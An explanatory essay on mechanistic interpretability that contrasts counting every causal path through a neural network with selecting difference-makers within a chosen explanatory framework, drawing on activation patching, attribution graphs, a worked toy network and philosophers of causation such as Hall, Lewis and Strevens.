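# Causal influence and explanatory relevance: two ways to identify which parts of a neural network drive its outputs

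## What it means to ask which part of a network drives an output

Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from training. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text and the output is a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the field's aim as finding the components "causally responsible for specific behaviors". A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, and its activation is the value it takes when the network processes a given input.

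The claim that a component is "causally responsible" for an output is ambiguous. It can mean that the component's activation influences the output by some route through the network, or that the component matters to one particular fact about the output, such as that the model answered yes. A component that shifts the output score slightly on every input, but never by enough to change an answer, is causally responsible in the first sense but perhaps not in the second.

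On the all-paths account, a component drives the output to the extent that it influences the output, counting every route between them. The difference-making account says that a component drives the output only if it is a difference-maker, meaning that it cannot be dropped from a causal account of the target behaviour (the fact about the output to be explained) without losing that behaviour.

"All-paths causal influence" is a convenient label for several measures. One adds up signed influences, another adds up their sizes, and a third records only whether a route exists, so a component can score high on one and zero on another. Applying the difference-making account requires first choosing an explanatory framework: the target behaviour, what to contrast it with, the background conditions, the variables, the inputs and the allowed interventions. The account borrows from the philosopher Michael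 Strevens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his theory starts with all the causal influences on an event and keeps those that make a difference to it.

### A trained network as a complete causal graph

In most sciences, the hard part of causal inquiry is finding out what affects what. Researchers who study a trained network know this before their first experiment. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of a language model with 7 billion parameters, describes how a network corresponds to a structural causal model. Such a model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model and follow a probability distribution, and endogenous variables, each computed by a function from its parents, the variables it depends on. In a network, the input text is exogenous, the activations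 and outputs are endogenous, and the functions are the network's own arithmetic with its trained parameters. The causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow (an edge) from each variable to every variable computed from it, so it is the same as the computation graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, holds that the two graphs are the same by definition.

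Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, with one position per token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, and the network converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token. Because each layer takes the whole running sum as its input, an early component can affect the output directly through the sum or through any combination of later layers. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied has 32 layers. A route from the first layer to the output can pass through or skip each of the other 31, so there are 2³¹ routes, over two billion, even if each layer counts as one step and connections between text positions are ignored.

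An intervention, written do(Z = z′) in standard notation, sets a component Z to a chosen value z′ while the rest of the network computes as usual. It replaces the function that computes Z with the constant z′, which removes the arrows into Z from the graph and keeps the arrows out of Z.

McGrath and colleagues remark that their situation is almost the opposite of the usual one in causal research. They know the causal model with certainty, down to single parameters. They can also read every variable at once and intervene quickly. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, and there is no agreed unit of analysis. Millière and Buckner (2024) make a stronger claim in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. They argue that one could write down a language model as a single giant mathematical function, but that this description would be useless on its own for explaining what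 the model does in a specific context.

Philosophers had met the problem of too many causes well before neural networks. In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis observed that any event we might want to explain stands at the end of a very long causal history, and he proposed that to explain an event is to give some information about that history. For a network's answer to one prompt, the history is finite and a computer can print all of it, but we still have to decide which part to cite in an explanation.

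Interpretability researchers describe their task in similar terms. Mueller and colleagues say the main challenge is to map the computation graph onto a smaller causal graph, which means deciding which components to filter out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise defines an interpretation as a causal graph much smaller than the computation graph it explains. Mueller and colleagues want the most general effects from the fewest causes, and they add the word "non-trivial" because otherwise one could treat the entire network as a single cause that explains everything. This preference is sensible, but nothing in the network's wiring requires it, and someone who wants a full inventory of influences could reasonably reject it.

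Which part of a network drives an output also depends on the choice of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical practice, treats the network and a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts or factual questions, together as the causal model. A component may vary a lot over one set of inputs and hardly at all over another.

### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

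Graphs of the same network can have coarser or finer nodes. A whole layer can serve as one node, which makes the search short but the result hard to interpret. A finer node can be a neuron, which is one number in the list that a layer produces, or an attention head, which is one of several units that run side by side in an attention layer. Each head computes how much weight to give to earlier positions in the text and passes on a weighted mix of information from them. Researchers can list neurons and heads and test them one at a time. Testing every set of neurons takes far more tests, since n neurons form 2ⁿ sets.

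We can also treat a layer's n activations as a point in an n-dimensional space. A single neuron is one axis of this space, and a weighted combination of neurons is a direction in it. A feature is a direction, or a subspace of several dimensions, that someone proposes as a unit of explanation. Proposing it does not establish that it has a meaning. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that causally relevant features need not line up with neurons, which is the main reason researchers look at directions. But there are infinitely many directions, so nobody can try them all, and finding good ones usually requires training an extra module, whose results vary with the training set-up and may not be faithful to the original network.

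In distributed encoding, many neurons jointly carry one piece of information, so a researcher who looks at any single neuron may find little of that information.

Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. Changing one feature therefore also disturbs others.

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. In a made-up example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". The circuit is the head, the neuron and the two words, and the rest of the network is irrelevant to the task. Real circuits are messier,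 and definitions vary. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* requires that a circuit reproduce the model's input-output behaviour by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda also test whether a circuit is sufficient, but note that they and much of the literature don't claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components. A component's presence in a published circuit is therefore not enough to show that the behaviour needs it.

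### Measuring the output

To measure what an intervention did, researchers need to express the network's output as a number. They usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit is the raw score the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A common test sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "Mary", so the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change this difference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes recovery of the logit difference as the standard measure in patching work.

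Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because transformer components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component that contributes +1 to the logit difference contributes about +1 whatever the other components do. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

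Another option is to record only whether the model gets the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes-or-no measure can miss components that contribute substantially but don't change the result, or attribute the whole effect to whichever one pushes the score over the threshold. They consider such measures better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis, since a right answer is in some sense what one cares about. Their warning makes most sense when the goal is to measure causal influence, because an explanation of the model's answer has to include what pushed the score over the threshold.

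### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's information and leaves the rest of the network running. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly unprincipled because zero has no special meaning inside most networks. Mean ablation instead uses the activation's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on an unrelated input. McGrath and colleagues resampled from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the results, because single substitutions gave noisy results. The choice of replacement can change which components look important.

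Ablating one component and checking whether the behaviour disappears is a test for but-for dependence, which means that the output would have been different if that component alone had been different. Mueller and colleagues trace the idea to Lewis's 1973 work and note that he later extended it to chains of causes and effects, in which a cause can be many steps away from its effect.

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input that the researcher has chosen on purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

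1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

A large shift towards "Paris" means that the component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. A patching result always reflects the difference between two inputs, so components that deal only with language and grammar, which these two prompts share, will not show up. If the second prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the experiment would find the components that carry the language of the prompt and might miss those that carry the landmark.

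The answer also depends on the direction of the patch. Patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the target behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. A researcher can put a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks (noising), or a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it returns (denoising). In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the attention head, the neuron and both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does not bring the behaviour back, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already reflects everything upstream of it.

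Researchers often describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field for AI safety, pairs ablation with necessity and interchange interventions with sufficiency, and it defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when it alone is active. The test it prescribes is weaker than this definition, because the rest of the network is still active when a researcher patches one component into a corrupted run. A positive result therefore shows only that the component restores the behaviour in that setting.

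### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention on a component can affect the output by many routes, so researchers split its effect by route. McGrath and colleagues give definitions for a component Z, an output Y and a fixed input u, where M stands for all variables except Z and Y.

- The total effect of changing Z from z to z′ is Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)). The researcher sets Z, lets the consequences spread, and compares outputs.
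- The direct effect is Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z)). The researcher sets Z but holds everything else at m(u), the values from the ordinary run, so that the change can reach Y only by the arrow from Z to Y.
- The indirect effect is Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)). Z keeps its ordinary value while the other variables take the values m̃ that go with the ablation.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) computes the indirect effect by subtracting the direct from the total. This works when contributions add up, but they don't always. Suppose that Y = Z × M, that M copies Z, and that Z falls from 1 to 0. Y then falls from 1 to 0, so the total effect is −1. The direct effect is also −1,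 because changing Z while holding M at 1 gives 0 × 1 = 0. The indirect effect, as McGrath and colleagues define it, is −1 too, because changing M while holding Z at 1 gives 1 × 0 = 0. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to −2, whereas subtraction would give an indirect effect of zero. How much of an influence is attributed to a given route can thus depend on how the effects are calculated.

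The terminology also varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the change in the output after an intervention on a component, when the consequences of that intervention are free to spread. McGrath and colleagues call the same quantity, up to its sign, the total effect. Mueller and colleagues call it indirect because they treat the input as the cause and the component as a mediator. Here the three terms keep the meanings in the list above.

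In a transformer, only components at the last text position can directly affect the next token, because information from earlier positions has to pass through an attention head first. Ablating a component removes its direct contribution and can also change what later components compute. McGrath and colleagues found that, across most layers of their model, the effect of ablating a component was poorly correlated with its direct effect. Ablation often did less damage than losing the direct contribution alone would have done, because later layers changed their outputs in response.

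To study single routes, researchers patch edges instead of nodes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives, and that patching all the edges that leave a node amounts to patching the node. Heimersheim and Nanda show that patching the paths between components distinguishes two arrangements that look identical when whole components are patched. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly and B boosts or dampens A's signal.

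### The example network N

A network small enough to check by hand makes these procedures concrete. N has one input, u, which is 0 or 1, and four components:

a = u, b = u, p = 2u, q = −2u

The output is y = min(1, a + b) + p + q, where min(1, a + b) is the smaller of 1 and a + b. The answer is "yes" if y exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Like the logit difference in a language model, y is a continuous score that determines a discrete answer.

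For u = 1 the components are a = 1, b = 1, p = 2 and q = −2, so y = min(1, 2) + 2 − 2 = 1 and the answer is yes. For u = 0 all four are 0, so y = 0 and the answer is no.

The table below gives y and the answer for two sets of interventions. In the middle column, the input is 1 and the listed components are set to zero. Here, this is the same as patching in their values from u = 0, but mean ablation would give different numbers. In the right-hand column, the input is 0 and the listed components take the values they have when u = 1.

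| Components changed | Input 1, components set to zero | Input 0, components patched from input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, yes | 0, no |
| a | 1, yes | 1, yes |
| b | 1, yes | 1, yes |
| a and b | 0, no | 1, yes |
| p | −1, no | 2, yes |
| q | 3, yes | −2, no |
| p and q | 1, yes | 0, no |

Each of the four components has a single arrow to y, so its direct effect equals its total effect. This equality depends on how one draws the graph. If min(1, a + b) gets its own node, s, the arithmetic of N doesn't change, but a now reaches y only through s. Patching a = 1 into the run with u = 0 has a total effect of +1 on y in either graph, but the effect is entirely direct without s and entirely indirect with it.

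## The case for counting every path of causal influence

N computes the same score from the same input whether or not we draw s as a separate node. Defenders of the all-paths account build on facts like this. They hold that a cause is whatever helped to produce the effect, and that this depends on the process that actually ran, not on what anyone later asks about it. If they are right, a researcher can list the influences in a run of the network once and use that list for every question about the run.

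### Production and influence

The philosopher Wesley Salmon looked for production in physics. His basic notion was the process, such as a billiard ball or a pulse of light travelling from a star. In his earlier theory, a process is causal if it can transmit a mark. A mark is a change that a single local interaction makes to a process, and the process transmits it if the change then appears at every later point without further interactions. A scratch on a billiard ball travels with the ball. When a shadow crosses a bump in a wall, its outline bends and then straightens again, so the shadow is only a pseudo-process. Salmon revised this theory in *Causality Without Counterfactuals*, where he counts a process as causal if it transmits a conserved quantity, such as momentum, energy or electric charge.

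Activations are not conserved quantities, since a layer can copy, double or erase a number. The mark theory fits neural networks better, because when researchers patch a component and follow the change through later layers, they are in effect marking it. When u = 1 in N, a mark on p reaches y, since setting p to zero lowers y by 2. If a is marked instead, the mark disappears at min(1, a + b) as long as b stays at 1.

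Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test detects. The other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In another example, Suzy flies a bombing mission and Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have stopped her. The success of the bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot doesn't help to produce it.

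According to Hall, production is transitive, meaning that whatever produces a producer of an event also produces the event. It runs through an unbroken chain of intermediate events. It is also intrinsic, meaning that the causal structure of a process depends only on its own non-causal character and the laws of nature. Billy's presence therefore cannot stop Suzy's throw from being a producer.

Hall uses these properties to construct a tentative definition of production. He calls a set of simultaneous events minimally sufficient for an effect if the effect would still have occurred had only those events occurred at that time, and no smaller subset would have been enough. In simple circumstances, each earlier moment has exactly one such set, and its members are the producers, provided that the sets for different moments fit together. In complicated circumstances, Hall looks for a simpler situation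 containing the same process and uses it as a blueprint for identifying the producers. When Suzy throws without Billy, her throw is a simple case of production, so it also counts as a producer when Billy throws too.

Under this definition, both a and b produce the value min(1, a + b) = 1 in N at u = 1. Neither is necessary, because either would have been enough. But a produces this value when b is 0, and the same process runs from a when b is 1, so a counts as a producer, and likewise b. This argument requires treating an activation of 1 as an event and an activation of 0 as the absence of one. That is natural for the on-off neurons in Hall's diagrams, but less so for a language model, where many activations are rarely exactly zero.

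Some philosophers think that only production is causation. *Production, not Dependence*, a dissertation on the metaphysics of causation, assigns dependence to the theory of explanation and claims that the productive causes determine which dependence relations hold. In *Causal Reality*, Strevens instead proposes that there is a single causal "stuff" and two levels of discourse about it. The difference-making account borrows from Strevens, but his view still includes something underlying that an inventory could describe.

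In his last theory of causation, *Causation as Influence*, David Lewis (2000) says that C influences E if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C would have led to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. An alteration is a version of an event, or a close alternative to it, with the time and manner specified very exactly. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the senior officer when orders conflict. If the major had kept silent, the soldiers would still have advanced. If he had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Considering a range of alterations therefore identifies the major as the cause, which the but-for test cannot do. Lewis then defines causation as a chain of such influences.

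Lewis's theory supports the all-paths account because it counts chains and allows one cause to have more influence than another. But it is not a theory of production, because Lewis defines influence entirely by what would have happened if things had been different. Schaffer, in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, objects that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and suggests that the theory leaves out physical connection. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, gives further counterexamples and notes that Lewis restricted the theory to deterministic worlds and to a notion of cause that does not distinguish important causes from unimportant ones. Both restrictions suit a trained network, which computes the same activations each time it is given the same input.

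Interpretability researchers don't have to settle this dispute, because they can get both the connections and the answers to what-if questions from a network's wiring. But the dispute still affects what to measure. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main theories completely reduces causation to something else, though some help to distinguish useful concepts, such as a contributing cause and a total cause. A component can contribute to the output along several routes and still have a total effect of zero.

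### Three ways to add up paths

The method for adding up routes comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who drew diagrams with arrows around 1920 to study heredity. Each arrow has a coefficient. In a model where effects add, the influence along a route is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total influence of one variable on another is the sum of these products over all directed routes.

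In a network, the slope of an edge can serve as Wright's coefficient. The slope is how much the target changes per unit change in the source, measured for a very small change while the target's other inputs stay fixed. Three measures follow from these slopes.

- Path existence asks only whether at least one directed route runs from the component to the output.
- The signed sum multiplies the slopes along each route and adds up the products, so positive and negative routes can cancel.
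- The unsigned sum adds up the sizes of the products and ignores their signs, so nothing can cancel.

By the chain rule, the signed sum equals the slope of the output with respect to the component. This slope is the total effect, per unit of change, of a very small intervention on the component. The unsigned sum does not generally correspond to the effect of any single intervention.

A computer can obtain these sums without listing the routes, which matters when there are more than two billion of them. Let A be a table of numbers, or matrix, with a row and a column for every node, where the entry A[t, s] is the slope of the edge from s to t, or zero if there is no such edge. Multiplying A by itself gives entries

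A²[t, s] = Σ A[t, m] × A[m, s],

with the sum running over every possible intermediate node m. A term differs from zero only if edges with non-zero slopes lead from s to m and from m to t, so A² adds up the products for all two-step routes. In the same way, Aᵏ adds up the products for all routes of k steps. The influence over routes of every length is therefore A + A² + A³ + …

This series stops, because the graph has no cycles. A route through n nodes cannot visit any node twice, so it has at most n − 1 edges, and Aⁿ consists entirely of zeros. Let I be the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix unchanged when multiplied with it. Multiplying out the brackets makes all the middle terms cancel:

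(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ⁻¹) = I − Aⁿ = I.

The second bracket is therefore the inverse of the first, (I − A)⁻¹. Subtracting I, which stands for the zero-step route from each node to itself, leaves

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The formula gives the signed sum when its entries are slopes, the unsigned sum when they are the slopes' absolute values, and the number of paths when they are 1 for every edge. In the last case, any result above zero means that a path exists.

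In N, four two-step routes lead from the input u to the score y, through a, b, p and q. At u = 1, the slopes from u to these components are 1, 1, 2 and −2. The slopes from p and q to y are both 1. Those from a and b are 0 because a + b is 2 and the minimum is already at its ceiling of 1, so a small change in either has no effect on y. Multiplying the slopes along each route gives 0, 0, 2 and −2, for a signed sum of 0 and an unsigned sum of 4. Changing u from 1 to 0 lowers y by exactly 1, which matches neither sum nor the number of routes.

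### Saturation

The signed sum of 0 is correct, but only for small changes in u. If u falls from 1 to 0.99, y stays at 1. This is because the function is saturated, meaning it has reached a region where it no longer responds to its inputs. Probabilities close to 100 percent behave similarly, though that doesn't make the components that raised them unimportant. All gradient attribution methods, which measure influence by slopes at a single input, can miss such components.

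A standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over inputs between a starting point and the actual input. In N, the contributions of p and q cancel for every u, so y = min(1, 2u). The slope of y is 2 when u is below 0.5 and 0 when u is above it. Its average from u = 0 to u = 1 is (2 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 1, which equals the change in y. For any function like this, the average slope multiplied by the distance travelled gives the total change. Averaging the slope along each route separately also shows where the change comes from.

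| Route | Product of slopes at u = 1 | Average from u = 0 to u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u → a → y | 0 | 0.5 |
| u → b → y | 0 | 0.5 |
| u → p → y | 2 | 2 |
| u → q → y | −2 | −2 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 1 |
| Unsigned sum | 4 | 5 |

The averaged signed sum now matches the experiment, and a and b share the credit for raising y from 0 to 1. Lewis's definition treats the case similarly. He counts a pattern as influence even if all small alterations of a cause lead to the same effect, as long as larger but not too distant alterations lead to different effects.

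But this remedy undermines the appeal of the all-paths account, which was that it didn't require comparing the actual input with another one. The average needs a starting point, and choosing one means choosing what to compare the actual input with. The choice affects the result, since starting at u = 0.5 would have given an average slope of 0. The average also relies on inputs such as u = 0.3, which N never receives in ordinary use.

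### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, is the most developed attempt to trace influence through a language model over many routes. It describes a method for drawing an attribution graph, a map of influences between features for one prompt, and applies it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. The method has five steps.

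1. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and high activity, so only a few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
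2. They adapt the substitute to one prompt. They freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier position) and the scaling factors that keep activations in range, and they add error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. On this prompt, the adapted model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly.
3. They draw a graph with nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. The weight of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold applies.
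4. They compute influence. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, divide by the total for each target so that its incoming edges sum to 1, and apply the formula (I − A)⁻¹ − I. If several output tokens are in play, they average the scores, weighted by each token's probability.
5. They prune the graph. They keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for roughly 98 percent of what remains.

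The ranking in step 4 is thus an unsigned sum, but it differs from the sum of slopes. Each edge now represents a share of the target's input, and a route's strength is the product of the shares along it.

In N, we can draw s = min(1, a + b) as its own node, as the method does with features. At u = 1, y receives 1 from s, 2 from p and −2 from q. The absolute values add up to 5, so the shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Since a and b each supply half of the input to s, each has an influence of 0.1 on y. Saturation no longer reduces their scores to zero, because the edges record what a and b add before the minimum caps the total at 1.

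Pruning can remove a, b and s entirely, though they make y equal to 1, and keep p and q, which cancel. The scores of the five nodes add up to 1.2, of which p and q make up 67 percent. Adding s would bring the total to 83 percent. If we rank only these nodes and keep them while the running total stays within 80 percent, as in Ameisen and colleagues' procedure, we keep only p and q. A slightly higher cut-off would also keep s. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, which would give p a score of two thirds, s one third and q zero.

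Ameisen and colleagues chose the pruning thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important routes and getting a readable graph. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt about an acronym, a 95 percent cut-off left 236 nodes, the default of 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58.

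Error terms leave a different kind of gap, because an error node feeds into other nodes but has no incoming edges, so any route traced back from the output to an error node ends there. In a representative comparison, 61 percent of influence could be traced back to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37 percent with a simpler design that has a separate transcoder for each layer. Errors accounted for the other 39 percent in the cross-layer transcoder. On a prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were errors, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

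An attribution graph describes the substitute, so its influence scores need testing on the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence over all routes predicted the size of the effect better than direct edges alone, which is evidence that multi-step routes matter. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. The researchers also note that their set-up almost guarantees the predicted direct effects, so such tests are informative about whether the predicted indirect effects follow. The results for indirect effects were weaker, because the substitute and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention but differed more in later layers.

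Even an unpruned graph omits some paths through the network. The method freezes attention patterns, so the graph leaves out any path by which a feature changes which tokens an attention head attends to. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer, but it cannot show that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. For this reason, the team considers the graphs essentially useless for some prompts.

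The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress other features that promote declining to answer. An answer to a question about Michael Jordan depends on this suppression. The case has the same structure as Billy's shot at the enemy pilot, since one event prevents another that would have prevented the result. Hall denies that absences can be producers, so on his theory a record of production can omit them without being defective. But someone who relied on that record would miss part of why the model answered. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to bring in a contrast between prompts with known and unknown names.

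In May 2025 Anthropic released code that generates the graphs for publicly available models. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs partially reveal the steps behind an output. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

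### What a full inventory offers

The best reason to count every path is that narrower tests can miss real contributions. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, discusses a firing squad of eight whose bullets would each have been fatal. The death does not depend on any one shooter, so a but-for test applied to one person at a time would count none of them as a cause, even though all eight bullets hit the victim. McDonnell says that every shooter made a contribution, even if none made the difference between life and death. Ameisen and colleagues similarly consider necessity too restrictive a standard for networks, because they often see several mechanisms contributing to one result in parallel, and a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output would have been the same without it.

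Their study of addition is a good example. For the prompt "36+59=", one set of features in Haiku promotes answers in roughly the right range, while another works like a lookup table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they yield 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. A researcher who tested only for the school method of carrying digits would have had little reason to look for these two sets of features. The graph requires no prior hypothesis about how the model adds, although other researchers had already found some of these heuristics by other means.

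Independence from the analyst's question is harder to defend. For a given graph, input and output token, the path sums are the same whatever contrast the analyst has in mind. But someone has to supply the graph, and Hall concedes that judgments about production are relative to a level of description. He imagines a unit that fires only when it receives signals from two neurons, so both seem to help produce its firing. Inside the unit, however, one of the signals only blocks something that would have stopped the other. Hall concludes that the neuron sending the blocking signal helps to produce the unit's output on the coarse description but not on the fine one.

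Attribution graphs also depend on a choice of units, because their nodes are features of a transcoder that someone chose to train. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had more specific features. The inventory of causal paths is therefore independent of the question being asked only once the units are fixed.

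Hall thinks no single list of causes serves every question equally well. If someone asks what led up to a window's breaking, Suzy's throw is a good answer. If they ask why it broke given that Billy had run to stop her, the answer is that he tripped, and mentioning her throw would be misleading. Hall also thinks production is the wrong guide to decisions. For example, a poor player who only wants the team to win should stay on the bench, even though playing is the only way to help produce the victory.

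### The objection that everything influences everything

The main objection to the account is that it counts far too many things as causes. Lewis noticed this problem in theories that count any difference to the time or manner of an event. On such theories, a distant planet is a cause of the bottle shattering, because its tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's rock slightly changes how the bottle shatters. The problem is more pressing in neural networks because their layers are densely connected. Nearly every early component has some path to the output, so the existence of a path barely distinguishes one component from another. Even an attribution graph, which contains only active features, can have millions of edges for a short prompt.

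McDonnell replies that the objection confuses two concepts. Lewis and Hall both set out to analyse causes in a broad sense, whether or not they are worth mentioning. In that sense, a dog barking nearby is one of the causes of a window's breaking, because the bark makes the glass vibrate slightly. Anyone who objects that the bark is irrelevant has switched to a selective concept of cause. McDonnell does not say which concept is the right one to analyse. The reply seems correct as a defence of the broad concept, but an interpretability researcher who asks which components are responsible for a behaviour learns very little if the answer is nearly all of them.

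The more useful reply is that influence comes in degrees. Lewis argues that we may ignore negligible influences, just as we call a box empty despite a little dust. But he notes that if the two rocks are nearly identical and arrive almost together, removing Suzy's throw would also make only a tiny difference. So he compares the two throws over a range of changes. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the shattering would have changed accordingly, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

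Some evidence supports this reply in the case of networks. Pruning a graph to a tenth of its nodes usually lowers its completeness score by only about 20 percent. If influence were spread evenly, that much pruning would remove most of what the graph explains. A fairly small set of features therefore accounts for much of the influence on the output for a given prompt. A ranking may well be enough for a researcher who wants to know where to look first.

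But the ranking depends on which sum is used, as we saw with N's scores, and on the units, since unsigned sums also change with the axes used to describe a layer. The ranking also has no natural cut-off, and the size of a component's influence on a score doesn't reliably indicate its effect on the answer. If a network with N's threshold of 0.5 scored 0.49 without some component, and that component added 0.02, the answer would change from no to yes, even though the component would rank near the bottom of any list of influences.

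## The case for difference-making within a chosen explanatory framework

Defenders of the difference-making account accept that a ranked list of influences truly describes the network, but they deny that it explains anything until someone specifies the behaviour to be explained. They then shorten the list by removing every influence they can, however large, as long as the rest still guarantee that behaviour.

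### Influence first, relevance second

Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, illustrates the idea with the murder of a sultan. Two assassins have poisoned his wine. The palace's very heavy chief eunuch is nearby, and his gravity slightly alters the paths of the molecules in the reaction that kills the sultan. The eunuch therefore physically influences the death, as does every other massive body in the area. Strevens regards such influence as real and fundamental, but thinks we learn almost nothing from hearing that someone had it. We want to know which influences made a difference to the fact that the sultan died.

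His theory therefore first collects the influences on an event and then selects the relevant ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens is willing to take the notion of influence from several rival theories, but he needs physics to supply causal relations of some kind, and some philosophers doubt that it does. This doubt matters less for a neural network, because its wiring supplies the influences. Like Lewis, Strevens considers only deterministic processes in his 2007 paper.

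For the second step he adapts a theory by the philosopher John Mackie. In simplified form, the theory is that c is a cause of e if c is a non-redundant part of some set of true conditions that is sufficient for e. Suppose a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball. The conditions include his throw, the position of the jar, the strength of gravity and the fact that nothing got in the way. Together with the laws of nature, these conditions entail that the jar breaks. To test each condition, we remove it and check whether the rest still entail that the jar breaks.

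Removing a condition means leaving it open, not negating it. If we remove gravity from the list, its strength could be anything, including strong enough to pull the ball to the ground before it reaches the jar. The remaining conditions then no longer entail that the jar breaks, so gravity stays on the list. Ablation is a narrower test, because setting a component to zero tests only one alternative value. A component can be removed in Mackie's sense only if the behaviour follows for every value the component might have had.

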